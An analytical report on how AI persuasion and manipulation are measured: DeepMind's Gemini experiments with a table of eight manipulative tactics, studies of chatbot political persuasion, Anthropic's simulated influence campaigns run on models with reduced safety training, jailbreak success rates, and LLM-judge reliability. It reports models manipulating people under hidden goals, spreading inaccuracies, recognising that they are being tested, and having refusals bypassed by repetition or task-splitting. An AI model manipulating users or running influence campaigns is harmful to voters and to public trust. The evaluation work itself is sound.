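Results from India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results from the UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to sign petitions, ask for advice and give up money in the policy and health experiments, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. American participants were more likely than British ones to donate to a policy campaign.

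Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a company shouldn't assume that results from one country hold in another. This is sensible, but their comparisons don't show that Gemini was better at manipulating people in some countries than in others. They combine everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards, so they partly measure how willing people are to sign things or part with a bonus. The policies, the funds and the value of the bonuses also varied between countries. A more direct test would compare the chatbot's advantage over the cards in each country.

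### Counting eight tactics

To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight manipulative "cues", which they chose from El-Sayed and colleagues' earlier list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Here is what each might look like if Lantern were promoting the tram:

| Cue | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating how many people will die on the roads without a tram |
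| Appeal to guilt | Suggesting that the voter is letting down disabled neighbours |
| Othering and maligning | Blaming selfish suburban drivers for all the city's problems |
| Doubt in one's environment | Hinting that the local newspaper can't be trusted |
| Doubt in one's perception | Suggesting that the voter has misremembered how bad the buses are |
| False promise | Assuring the voter that their house will double in value |
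| Social conformity pressure | Stressing that everyone else on the street supports the tram |
| False urgency or scarcity | Insisting that the voter must decide today |

An LLM judge read all of Gemini's responses in the policy experiments and marked the cues in each. The overall propensity is the share of responses with at least one cue, so a response with three cues counts once. The researchers left out finance and health because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations. The judge was about 95 per cent accurate on clear cases but only 57 per cent accurate on a set of deliberately difficult ones, so the propensity figures are approximate.

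Under explicit steering, 30.3 per cent of responses contained a manipulative cue. Under non-explicit steering, 8.8 per cent did, although nobody had asked for manipulation and the instructions ruled out deception. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering and maligning. A person's chance of encountering a cue during a whole conversation can be higher than the rate per response. If each response had an independent 8.8 per cent chance of containing a cue, 37 per cent of five-response conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912^5 ≈ 0.37).

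The researchers also ran separate conversations in which a language model played the participant. The rates were roughly double those with real people, at 64.5 per cent under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. When they asked Gemini only to help the simulated person reach a decision, the rate was 1.9 per cent. This suggests a hidden goal is enough to bring out much of the manipulation. Companies that test only with simulated people, as Anthropic does in its multi-turn election test, may therefore get results that differ from those with real people.

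### More manipulation without much more effect

In the policy experiments, the share of responses with manipulative cues more than tripled when Gemini was told to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two sets of instructions. Across all three subjects, telling Gemini to manipulate worked significantly better than the other instructions in only 3 of 12 comparisons: strengthening beliefs in finance, and both belief outcomes in health.

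The tactics may still have helped. The odds ratio for explicit steering was at least as high as the one for non-explicit steering in all 12 comparisons, which would be surprising if the tactics did nothing. A small benefit could easily go undetected with a few hundred people in each group. But any benefit was far smaller than the difference in the number of cues.

People changed less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Perhaps people resent attempts to frighten them, or perhaps Gemini appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign these cues at random, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also tested many associations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

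Counting cues in transcripts therefore can't replace the human experiment. Measuring efficacy alone isn't enough either, because a model that frightens people without persuading them still does process harm. Participants' own ratings are not much help in detecting manipulation. In the policy experiments, participants rated the explicitly steered model 3.5 out of 5 on average for offering a "balanced and objective perspective", and the non-explicitly steered one 3.7.

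Efficacy also counts every change of mind, whatever caused it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". If Gemini won people over mainly with facts and arguments, it would have done so under both sets of instructions, and adding guilt or fear would have made little difference. Two large studies from 2025 suggest that chatbots usually persuade people with facts and arguments.

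### Persuasion by volume of facts

In the larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. They also included a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

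The facts-and-evidence strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group. The basic instruction moved them by 8.3 points, and appealing to moral values did worse than that. On average, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Additional training made more difference than model size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect, a larger gap than the researchers predicted from making a model a hundred times larger. The researchers also had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn from a small open model that could run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, as high as the older GPT-4o's. A company's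 safeguards can't prevent someone from doing this with a model they have downloaded.

The most persuasive versions also tended to be the least accurate. A language model that checked the claims by searching the web, and mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent with other strategies. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 29.7 per cent would be inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

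The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims runs out of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

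The other study, by Lin and colleagues, tested persuasion in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The conversations moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than an average political advertisement does, and people who had opposed the candidate moved furthest. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points in similar experiments. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because voters there had already heard so much about Harris and Trump.

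Lin and colleagues checked the transcripts for 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information that is useful to one side than to the other. A company that tested its model only on left-leaning arguments would therefore overestimate the model's overall accuracy.

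These findings show a gap in DeepMind's propensity measure. Misrepresenting information is manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but a false claim, unless it is a promise, is not by itself one of the eight cues. A chatbot could make twenty confident claims about the tram, six of them wrong, without appealing to fear or guilt or using any other cue. Its propensity would be zero, yet it would probably persuade more people than a chatbot that tried to make them feel guilty. Testers would need to check whether the claims are true as well as count the cues.

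*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, including four world champions. The models won by 4.6 points. They wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed unable to check accuracy for themselves, as their sense that their partner had lied had almost no relation to how much of what it said was false.

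### Small stakes and unknown interests

Ethics limits what any of these experiments can measure. Researchers can't persuade participants to give up their savings or take something dangerous, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and put at most a few dollars at risk. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm", which researchers can't ethically inflict on participants.

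It isn't clear that the participants were harmed, even slightly. Outcome harm requires a change against the person's own interests, and the researchers had Gemini argue for the steady fund with some people and the risky fund with others. Nobody knows which fund suited each person. If the choice had been real, moving someone towards the steady fund might have helped them. The experiments therefore show that Gemini can change people's decisions, but readers have to infer that it could change them for the worse.

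Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. People might be easier to influence when choosing between two supplements they have just heard of, and might think much harder about their own pensions. But someone who is ill, lonely or in debt may be easier to influence than a paid participant with little at stake. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship and romance. They also used only text, and a voice might be harder to resist. King says Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next, and is exploring how to test deeply held beliefs ethically.

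Hackenburg and colleagues later tested real spending, though still on a small scale. In their 2026 study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence. The AI model's effect was much clearer than Gemini's effect on donations to invented campaign groups. This may be partly because people knew the charity, and because the comparison was with an unrelated chat instead of one-sided cards.

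### Whether the effects last

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and actions immediately after the conversation, so they don't know whether anyone still held the new view a week later. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chats with GPT-4o, has the same limitation. Researchers who followed up with their participants found that most of the effect faded but some remained.

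| Study | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | One month | About a third of the effect |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points out of 12.9 |

In the 2026 study, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants a new choice four and a half months later. For an election, timing matters more than these long-run figures, because a conversation in the last week of a campaign could keep much of its effect until polling day, and voters who change their minds afterwards don't alter the result.

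A chatbot that people use every day could also repeat its message. *Talk2AI (2026)* provides data on people who discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model over four weeks. But the researchers set the topic, which ordinary users choose themselves.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot resembling the commercial ones and gave registered voters in three US states a month to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other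 participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The single open conversation moved views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of secret persuasion, which moved them by 0.05. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by one, an effect small enough to be due to chance.

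The secret campaign was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weakness, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than several minutes of argument. Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

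Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because they guarantee a conversation that rarely happens in ordinary use. The same criticism applies to DeepMind's experiments, in which Gemini's goal was secret but the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In a smaller test closer to that design, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to present it favourably. The effect was about half as large as in the open conversation, and more than half of it remained three weeks later. A hidden goal can therefore work reasonably well once people are talking about the subject.

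The eight-week result is more reassuring for some products than for others. Only about 0.7 per cent of the conversations on Velez and colleagues' chatbot were about the midterm elections. But Lantern is due to launch a month before a vote, and many of its users will come to it with political questions.

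## Simulated influence campaigns run by AI agents

In each of the experiments on human participants, a chatbot talked to one person at a time. An influence operation also involves planning, inventing personas and keeping their stories consistent, posting for weeks, tracking what gets a response, and recovering when a platform removes some of the accounts. If people do all this, their wages limit the size of the campaign. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task on its own, might do most of it for the cost of the computing.

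Tests of single texts would miss that change. In the example of the forty invented residents who support a new car park, a new model might write their posts no better than the old one did. It might still be far more useful to the agency behind them because it can keep all forty posting for a month without help. Counts of conversations that break the rules, such as Anthropic's, could also miss the change, because one agent session could contain an entire campaign.

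### A mock social network

Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a whole influence campaign by itself. The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 still had a separate section on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that card part by part in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The testers connect a model to several simulated social media platforms, give it tools to open accounts, post and track how its posts perform, and tell it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how much the model can do at once, so a model that writes good propaganda but stops after the first ban should score badly.

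In one scenario, voter suppression, the model has to fake a grassroots movement that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, domestic polarisation, it has to find the divisions between groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture. The polarisation campaign needn't mention a candidate or make a false claim, so a test limited to election falsehoods would not cover it.

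Anthropic rebuilt its test of simulated influence campaigns for the release of Claude Opus 5 in July, on the grounds that platforms' defences and operators' methods had both become more sophisticated. The first version already included moderation and opposition from other users, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test. In the new version, opening an account takes more steps, the model can read replies to its posts, and the imaginary client may change the campaign's aim halfway through. The difficulty now depends on the number of personas and platforms and the length of the campaign, rather than on how strongly the platforms resist.

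### Testing without the safety training

Both scenarios clearly violate Anthropic's usage policy, so an ordinary Claude model correctly refuses them, but its refusal doesn't show how well it could run a campaign. Anthropic therefore runs the simulation on a helpful-only model, a test version with its safety training removed or reduced. The result indicates how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole it.

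Anthropic uses the term "helpful-only" somewhat inconsistently. The Opus 5 system card defines a helpful-only model as a version without any safeguards, but describes the one in this simulation as having "reduced harmlessness training". Any remaining reluctance could make the score understate what the model can do. However, someone who tricks the ordinary product into helping would probably do worse than the helpful-only score suggests, because the product might start refusing mid-campaign.

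In April, the fully trained models refused nearly every task, and in July and September Anthropic reported that they refused to take part at all. These refusals are limited evidence of how the models would respond to real misuse, because the test instructions describe the campaign openly, while a real operator could divide it into innocent-looking requests, as the Iranian operatives did with ChatGPT.

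Anthropic's other agent tests suggest that refusals are less reliable when the tasks vary more. One test has 112 malicious computer tasks covering surveillance, creating and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent of them, but Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused only 85.71 per cent. Both models had their safety training but not the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Later that month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models it compared as coding and computer-use agents.

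### Scores out of 32

Each model attempts both scenarios eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which makes 48 campaigns. Before July, Anthropic ran each one only three times. It grades every campaign against a rubric, a list of criteria worth up to 32 points, and publishes the median score at the hardest level. These are the July and September results, all for helpful-only versions:

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
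|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The median of eight attempts is halfway between the fourth and fifth scores in ranked order, so it describes a typical campaign but doesn't show how good the best one was. A model that scored 23 four times and 24 four times would have a median of 23.5, and so would a model that scored 10, 12, 18, 23, 24, 30, 31 and 32. An operator who could make several attempts would much prefer the second model, because its best campaign scored 32 rather than 24.

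Anthropic gives a margin of error for its election conversations but not for these medians, so the half-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on voter suppression probably isn't meaningful. Mythos 5.1's lead is harder to dismiss because it scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios, and Anthropic used the same method as in July. Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and was slightly less capable than it, but more capable than Opus 5.

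In April, Anthropic reported that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards. It later changed the platforms, the difficulty levels and the rubric, so the published figures can't be used to measure how much models improved between April and July.

A total score can also hide why a campaign fell short. If one model lost six points for dull writing and another lost six because the platforms banned all its accounts in the first week, both would score 26, even though the second campaign would have collapsed. Anthropic says it revised the rubric to make grading more consistent and closer to real operations, but the July card doesn't list the criteria.

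### What would count as a dangerous score

In April, Anthropic concluded that the most capable models would still need substantial human direction. In July, it judged that Opus 5 would also need this "for many operational steps", and described the helpful-only version as well below the capability needed to run an operation by itself. Opus 5 had earned 73 per cent of the available points in one scenario and 81 per cent in the other. The judgement could still be right if the missing points were for steps essential to a campaign. But Anthropic didn't explain in July how it reached its judgement from the scores, or what score would have changed it.

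The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for harmful manipulation. They come from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors |
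| Tier 2 | Run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10 per cent human oversight; build relationships and exploit trust; change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing |

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 scored "within the range associated with" Tier 2, but the card doesn't give the score at which that range begins. The published results allow a rough estimate. In July, Anthropic described a model that scored 26.0 in the polarisation scenario as "well below" the capability for an autonomous operation. In September, it placed a model that scored 28.5 in the Tier 2 range. If the two descriptions refer to much the same threshold and Anthropic judged each scenario separately, the cut-off is between those scores. It is odd to call a model "well below" a cut-off at most 2.5 points away, so Anthropic may have based the July verdict mainly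 on reading the campaigns. If so, the scores mattered less than their place in the card suggests.

Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2. The scores rise with each model, and he asks what score would have crossed the threshold. He agrees with the company's decision in that case but doubts the method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

Anthropic classified the Tier 2 result for Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test appears to be saturated, meaning the model performs at or near the limit of what the simulation can measure. Second, Tier 2 depends partly on effects on people, such as whether someone comes to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts, and the simulation included no people.

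Saturation is a poor reason for reassurance. When a model gets nearly everything right in a simulation, the result doesn't show how much more the model could do, and it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic accepts that the helpful-only version "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns", so it has largely replaced its earlier argument about human direction with doubts about whether the campaigns would work.

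The lack of human participants is a better reason, but it also means that no score could have proved that a model had reached Tier 2, since even a perfect 32 wouldn't show the effects on people. A low score can still rule Tier 2 out, because a model that can't run the accounts fails the threshold however persuasive it is. The simulation therefore becomes much less useful as models get better at it. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic replacement and continuing to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime.

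The replacement will also need to measure human oversight. The simulated client may change the instructions, but the rubric score doesn't measure how much human help the model would need to finish the job. The "10 per cent" figure is also ambiguous. If a person makes 15 of a campaign's 200 decisions, the share is 7.5 per cent, but those 15 might be the only ones that mattered, or take up most of the working hours. Testers could let an experienced person step in whenever the model got stuck, then report how often that happened, how long it took and what the campaign scored with and without the help.

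### Autonomy and extra help

Anthropic describes the simulation as a test of whether a model could give a malicious actor meaningful "uplift", meaning capabilities they would otherwise lack. Its conclusion in July was about autonomy, which is a separate question from uplift. A model that needs a person to take charge every few hours could still let five people do the work of fifty, and an operator who wants to discredit a candidate has no particular reason to automate everything.

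To measure uplift, testers would need to compare people working with and without the model. Suppose five experienced investigators run the voter suppression campaign on the mock platforms and score 20 out of 32 without the model and 30 with it. The model scores 24 on its own and can't run a reliable campaign, but it has added ten points to the investigators' score. If they had scored 29 without it, it would have added only one point.

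Anthropic's table doesn't include a human score, so it is hard to say whether 23.5 is amateur or professional performance. The company has staff who investigate real influence operations and could supply one. It already uses uplift trials as part of the evidence for its catastrophic risk assessments, so testing people would not be new to it.

### What the simulation leaves out

Claude models play the people whom the campaign tries to influence, and they may not react as real people would. They might find another Claude model's posts unusually convincing because the style is familiar, or they might be unusually good at recognising them. The tested model may also behave differently with simulated people. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics about twice as often on simulated participants as on real ones.

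The simulation's bans and limits imitate what platforms do, but real platforms also employ investigators, change their methods and receive tips from outside researchers, so they could be harder to fool. They can also be slow, as X was to suspend the account behind the false Talarico video. An operator who needs just one successful post before polling day may not care whether the accounts survive for several weeks, though a model that lost all its accounts early in the simulation would presumably lose points.

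The model can track the response to its posts, but the simulation can't measure any **effect on votes** because simulated users don't vote. Popular posts may change few minds. Posts that people scroll past may persuade as little as the chatbot's occasional remarks in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, unless the campaign can draw people into longer exchanges. This is presumably why Tier 2 includes building relationships.

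The model might also detect that the platforms are fake. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's general behavioural audits, which use invented situations. A judge found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These audits didn't include the influence campaigns, and cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes a model's behaviour. In a simulated campaign, a model that detects the test might make less effort because nothing is at stake, or take risks with its accounts that would ruin a real operation.

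### Outside testers and other developers

Outsiders took part in several of Anthropic's other tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and examined its behaviour more generally. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Mythos 5.1's public version against hidden instructions. The July card mentions no outside tester for the influence campaigns, so Anthropic built the model and the mock platforms, wrote the rubric and interpreted the scores. An institute with its own simulation could check whether the models rank in the same order on different platforms.

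Google DeepMind's published experiments on manipulation involved real participants, but they did not have Gemini manage accounts or evade a ban. The company's planned research on AI agents could include those tasks.

The two methods could be combined without endangering a real election. Researchers could invent a town with a dispute over a tram line and pay several hundred people to use a closed social network for two weeks. Participants would agree beforehand that some accounts might be fake. An agent would run some of the personas in half of the groups. The researchers would compare the groups' opinions, trust and votes in a mock ballot, then explain the experiment to participants and measure again a month later. Warning people about fake accounts would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study might underestimate the effect. It would also cost too much to run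 anything like 48 campaigns for every new model. But even a few would provide the evidence about trust and lasting beliefs that Anthropic lacked when it called the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive.

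## How far the scores can be trusted

Two equally safe chatbots can have very different attack success rates (the share of attempts that succeed), because testers disagree about what counts as one attempt. Suppose Lantern's testers send each forbidden request once and report a rate of 1 per cent. Testers for a rival chatbot send each request 100 times and record a success if any of the 100 replies is harmful. If every try has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the rival's reported rate would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634).

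### Tries, prompts and definitions of success

Some published comparisons are just as unequal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and other Microsoft staff examine a study that compared two ways of getting round a model's safety training. The study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for an older one. But the new method's rate was based on the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older method's was based on a single reply.

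Chouldechova and colleagues then tested simple repetition on a small version of Llama 2. They sent each harmful request 50 times, unaltered, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in another study had scored 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent effectiveness of specialised attacks may come from repetition.

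The 63 per cent figure also assumes that every request has the same chance of working. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average chance per try is still 1 per cent, but trying each request 100 times gives a success rate of only 1 per cent. Testers therefore can't calculate one rate from the other, and should publish both, with the number of tries. The single-try rate is closer to what a casual user would get, while the 100-try rate is closer to what a propagandist with a script would get, but takes 100 times as much testing to measure.

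The choice of prompts matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another study had classed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying with one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign scripts, so a model could truthfully answer "yes" without writing any. The study reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that the models produce banned political content much more readily than the prompts can show.

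Changing the definition of success can even reverse which of two models looks safer. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, attacks counted as successful 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored them. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must estimate its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A company that runs one fixed test on successive models can meet the first condition fairly easily. Two companies with different usage policies, prompts and numbers of tries usually can't.

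### What a perfect score proves

Four of the five Claude models in Anthropic's July results had no failures on the company's 300 harmful election prompts, but their true failure rates may not be zero. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent prompts without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the 95 per cent upper limit on each model's failure rate is about 1 per cent. After a perfect score, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 prompts without a failure.

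Suppose Lantern gets the same perfect score and then receives 4,000 harmful election requests a day. The score is consistent with no harmful replies, but also with about 40 a day, or 1,200 in the month before the vote.

Even that limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If Lantern's testers had written 30 requests and made ten slight variations of each, the 300 results might be little more informative than 30, and the limit would be closer to 10 per cent. A perfect score on single messages is also weak evidence of how a model handles long conversations, in which Claude Opus 5 failed about one time in eleven.

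The result also depends on the grader. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents, and flagged nothing in one part of the study. If Lantern's judge also misses four out of five harmful replies, a run in which it flags none of 300 replies is consistent with a failure rate of about 5 per cent instead of 1. Having people read all 300 replies would fix this, but would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

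### Checking an LLM judge against people

To validate an LLM judge, researchers have people label a sample of responses using the judge's written instructions, then compare their labels with the judge's. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 responses spread across models, subjects and types of task. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels, which showed how closely two people would agree.

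A raw agreement rate can make a bad judge look good. If 99 per cent of replies are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 99 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), the judges decided whether a model had identified the specific way a video misled viewers, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.89. The task in the study of epistemic authority was vaguer, since it involved deciding what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a person, and only 0.54 between the two people.

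Manipulation is also hard to grade. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained people scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score to only 35 per cent. An LLM judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.57. Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues had similar trouble with difficult cases.

The reliability of LLM judges also varies by language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), LLM judges decided whether models had complied with requests for misinformation. They typically agreed with people more than 85 per cent of the time, but notably less often in Igbo. Lantern's testers would therefore have to validate their judge separately in the minority language, with people who speak it.

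### False alarms and how to correct for them

A judge can make two kinds of error, and each has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Together they determine the rate that testers will see, on average:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a sensitivity of 87.1 per cent and a specificity of 96.8 per cent for a judge that compared criticisms of scientific papers. Suppose Lantern's judge has the same sensitivity and specificity, and that 1 per cent of 10,000 replies are harmful.

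| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Acceptable reply | 317 | 9,583 | 9,900 |
| Total | 404 | 9,596 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 404 replies, so the observed rate is about 4 per cent, four times the true rate. Of those flags, 78 per cent are false alarms. Acceptable replies outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare.

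Testers who know the judge's error rates can work backwards:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Lantern, this gives (0.0404 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ 0.839, or about 1 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the judge's specificity were 97.5 per cent, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 1.8 per cent, and if it were 96 per cent, a true rate of only 0.05 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero.

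Estimating the error rates takes human labels. In one example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), testers need about 200 labelled replies to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width might be enough to compare failure rates of 20 and 40 per cent, but it is too wide to measure a rate of 1 per cent.

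When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people read every reply the judge flags. Reading Lantern's 404 flagged replies would take about 34 hours and remove all the false alarms, leaving 87 real failures. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, testers still need its sensitivity, which they can measure only on replies they know to be harmful. To find 100 of those in a random sample, they would have to read about 10,000 replies. They could instead produce some with a helpful-only model, but those might be more blatant than the ordinary product's failures and so easier to catch.

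A judge's errors can also favour one model over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet their measured attack success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. The judge flags 76 per cent of the first system's harmful replies and 16 per cent of its acceptable ones, compared with 90 and 30 per cent for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. A judge from the same family as the tested model may also agree with it because the two share assumptions, a concern that *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises about Anthropic. Adding a judge from another company costs little, but people still have to settle the cases on which the judges differ.

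### When people disagree about the truth

The correction formula assumes that there is a right label. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree on it or have a procedure for settling disagreements. That is reasonable for a question about a registration deadline, but less so if a voter asks Lantern whether new constituency boundaries were drawn to help the governing party. One rater might mark "critics say so" as a fair summary and another as an evasion.

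Testers can improve agreement by asking a simpler question. In the study of epistemic authority, the judge matched the label both experts had chosen only 45 per cent of the time when it had four options for what had happened to a disputed claim. When the researchers asked only whether the model had kept or dropped the claim, the figure rose to 85 per cent. But two options can't distinguish a model that adds a sensible qualification from one that repeats the claim unchanged, a difference that often matters in politics.

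The choice of raters can also change a judge's apparent accuracy. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled separate samples of claims by whether the cited sources supported them. Three LLM judges agreed with one person 80 to 90 per cent of the time and with the other 90 to 95 per cent. One judge flagged 12 claims that the first person had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

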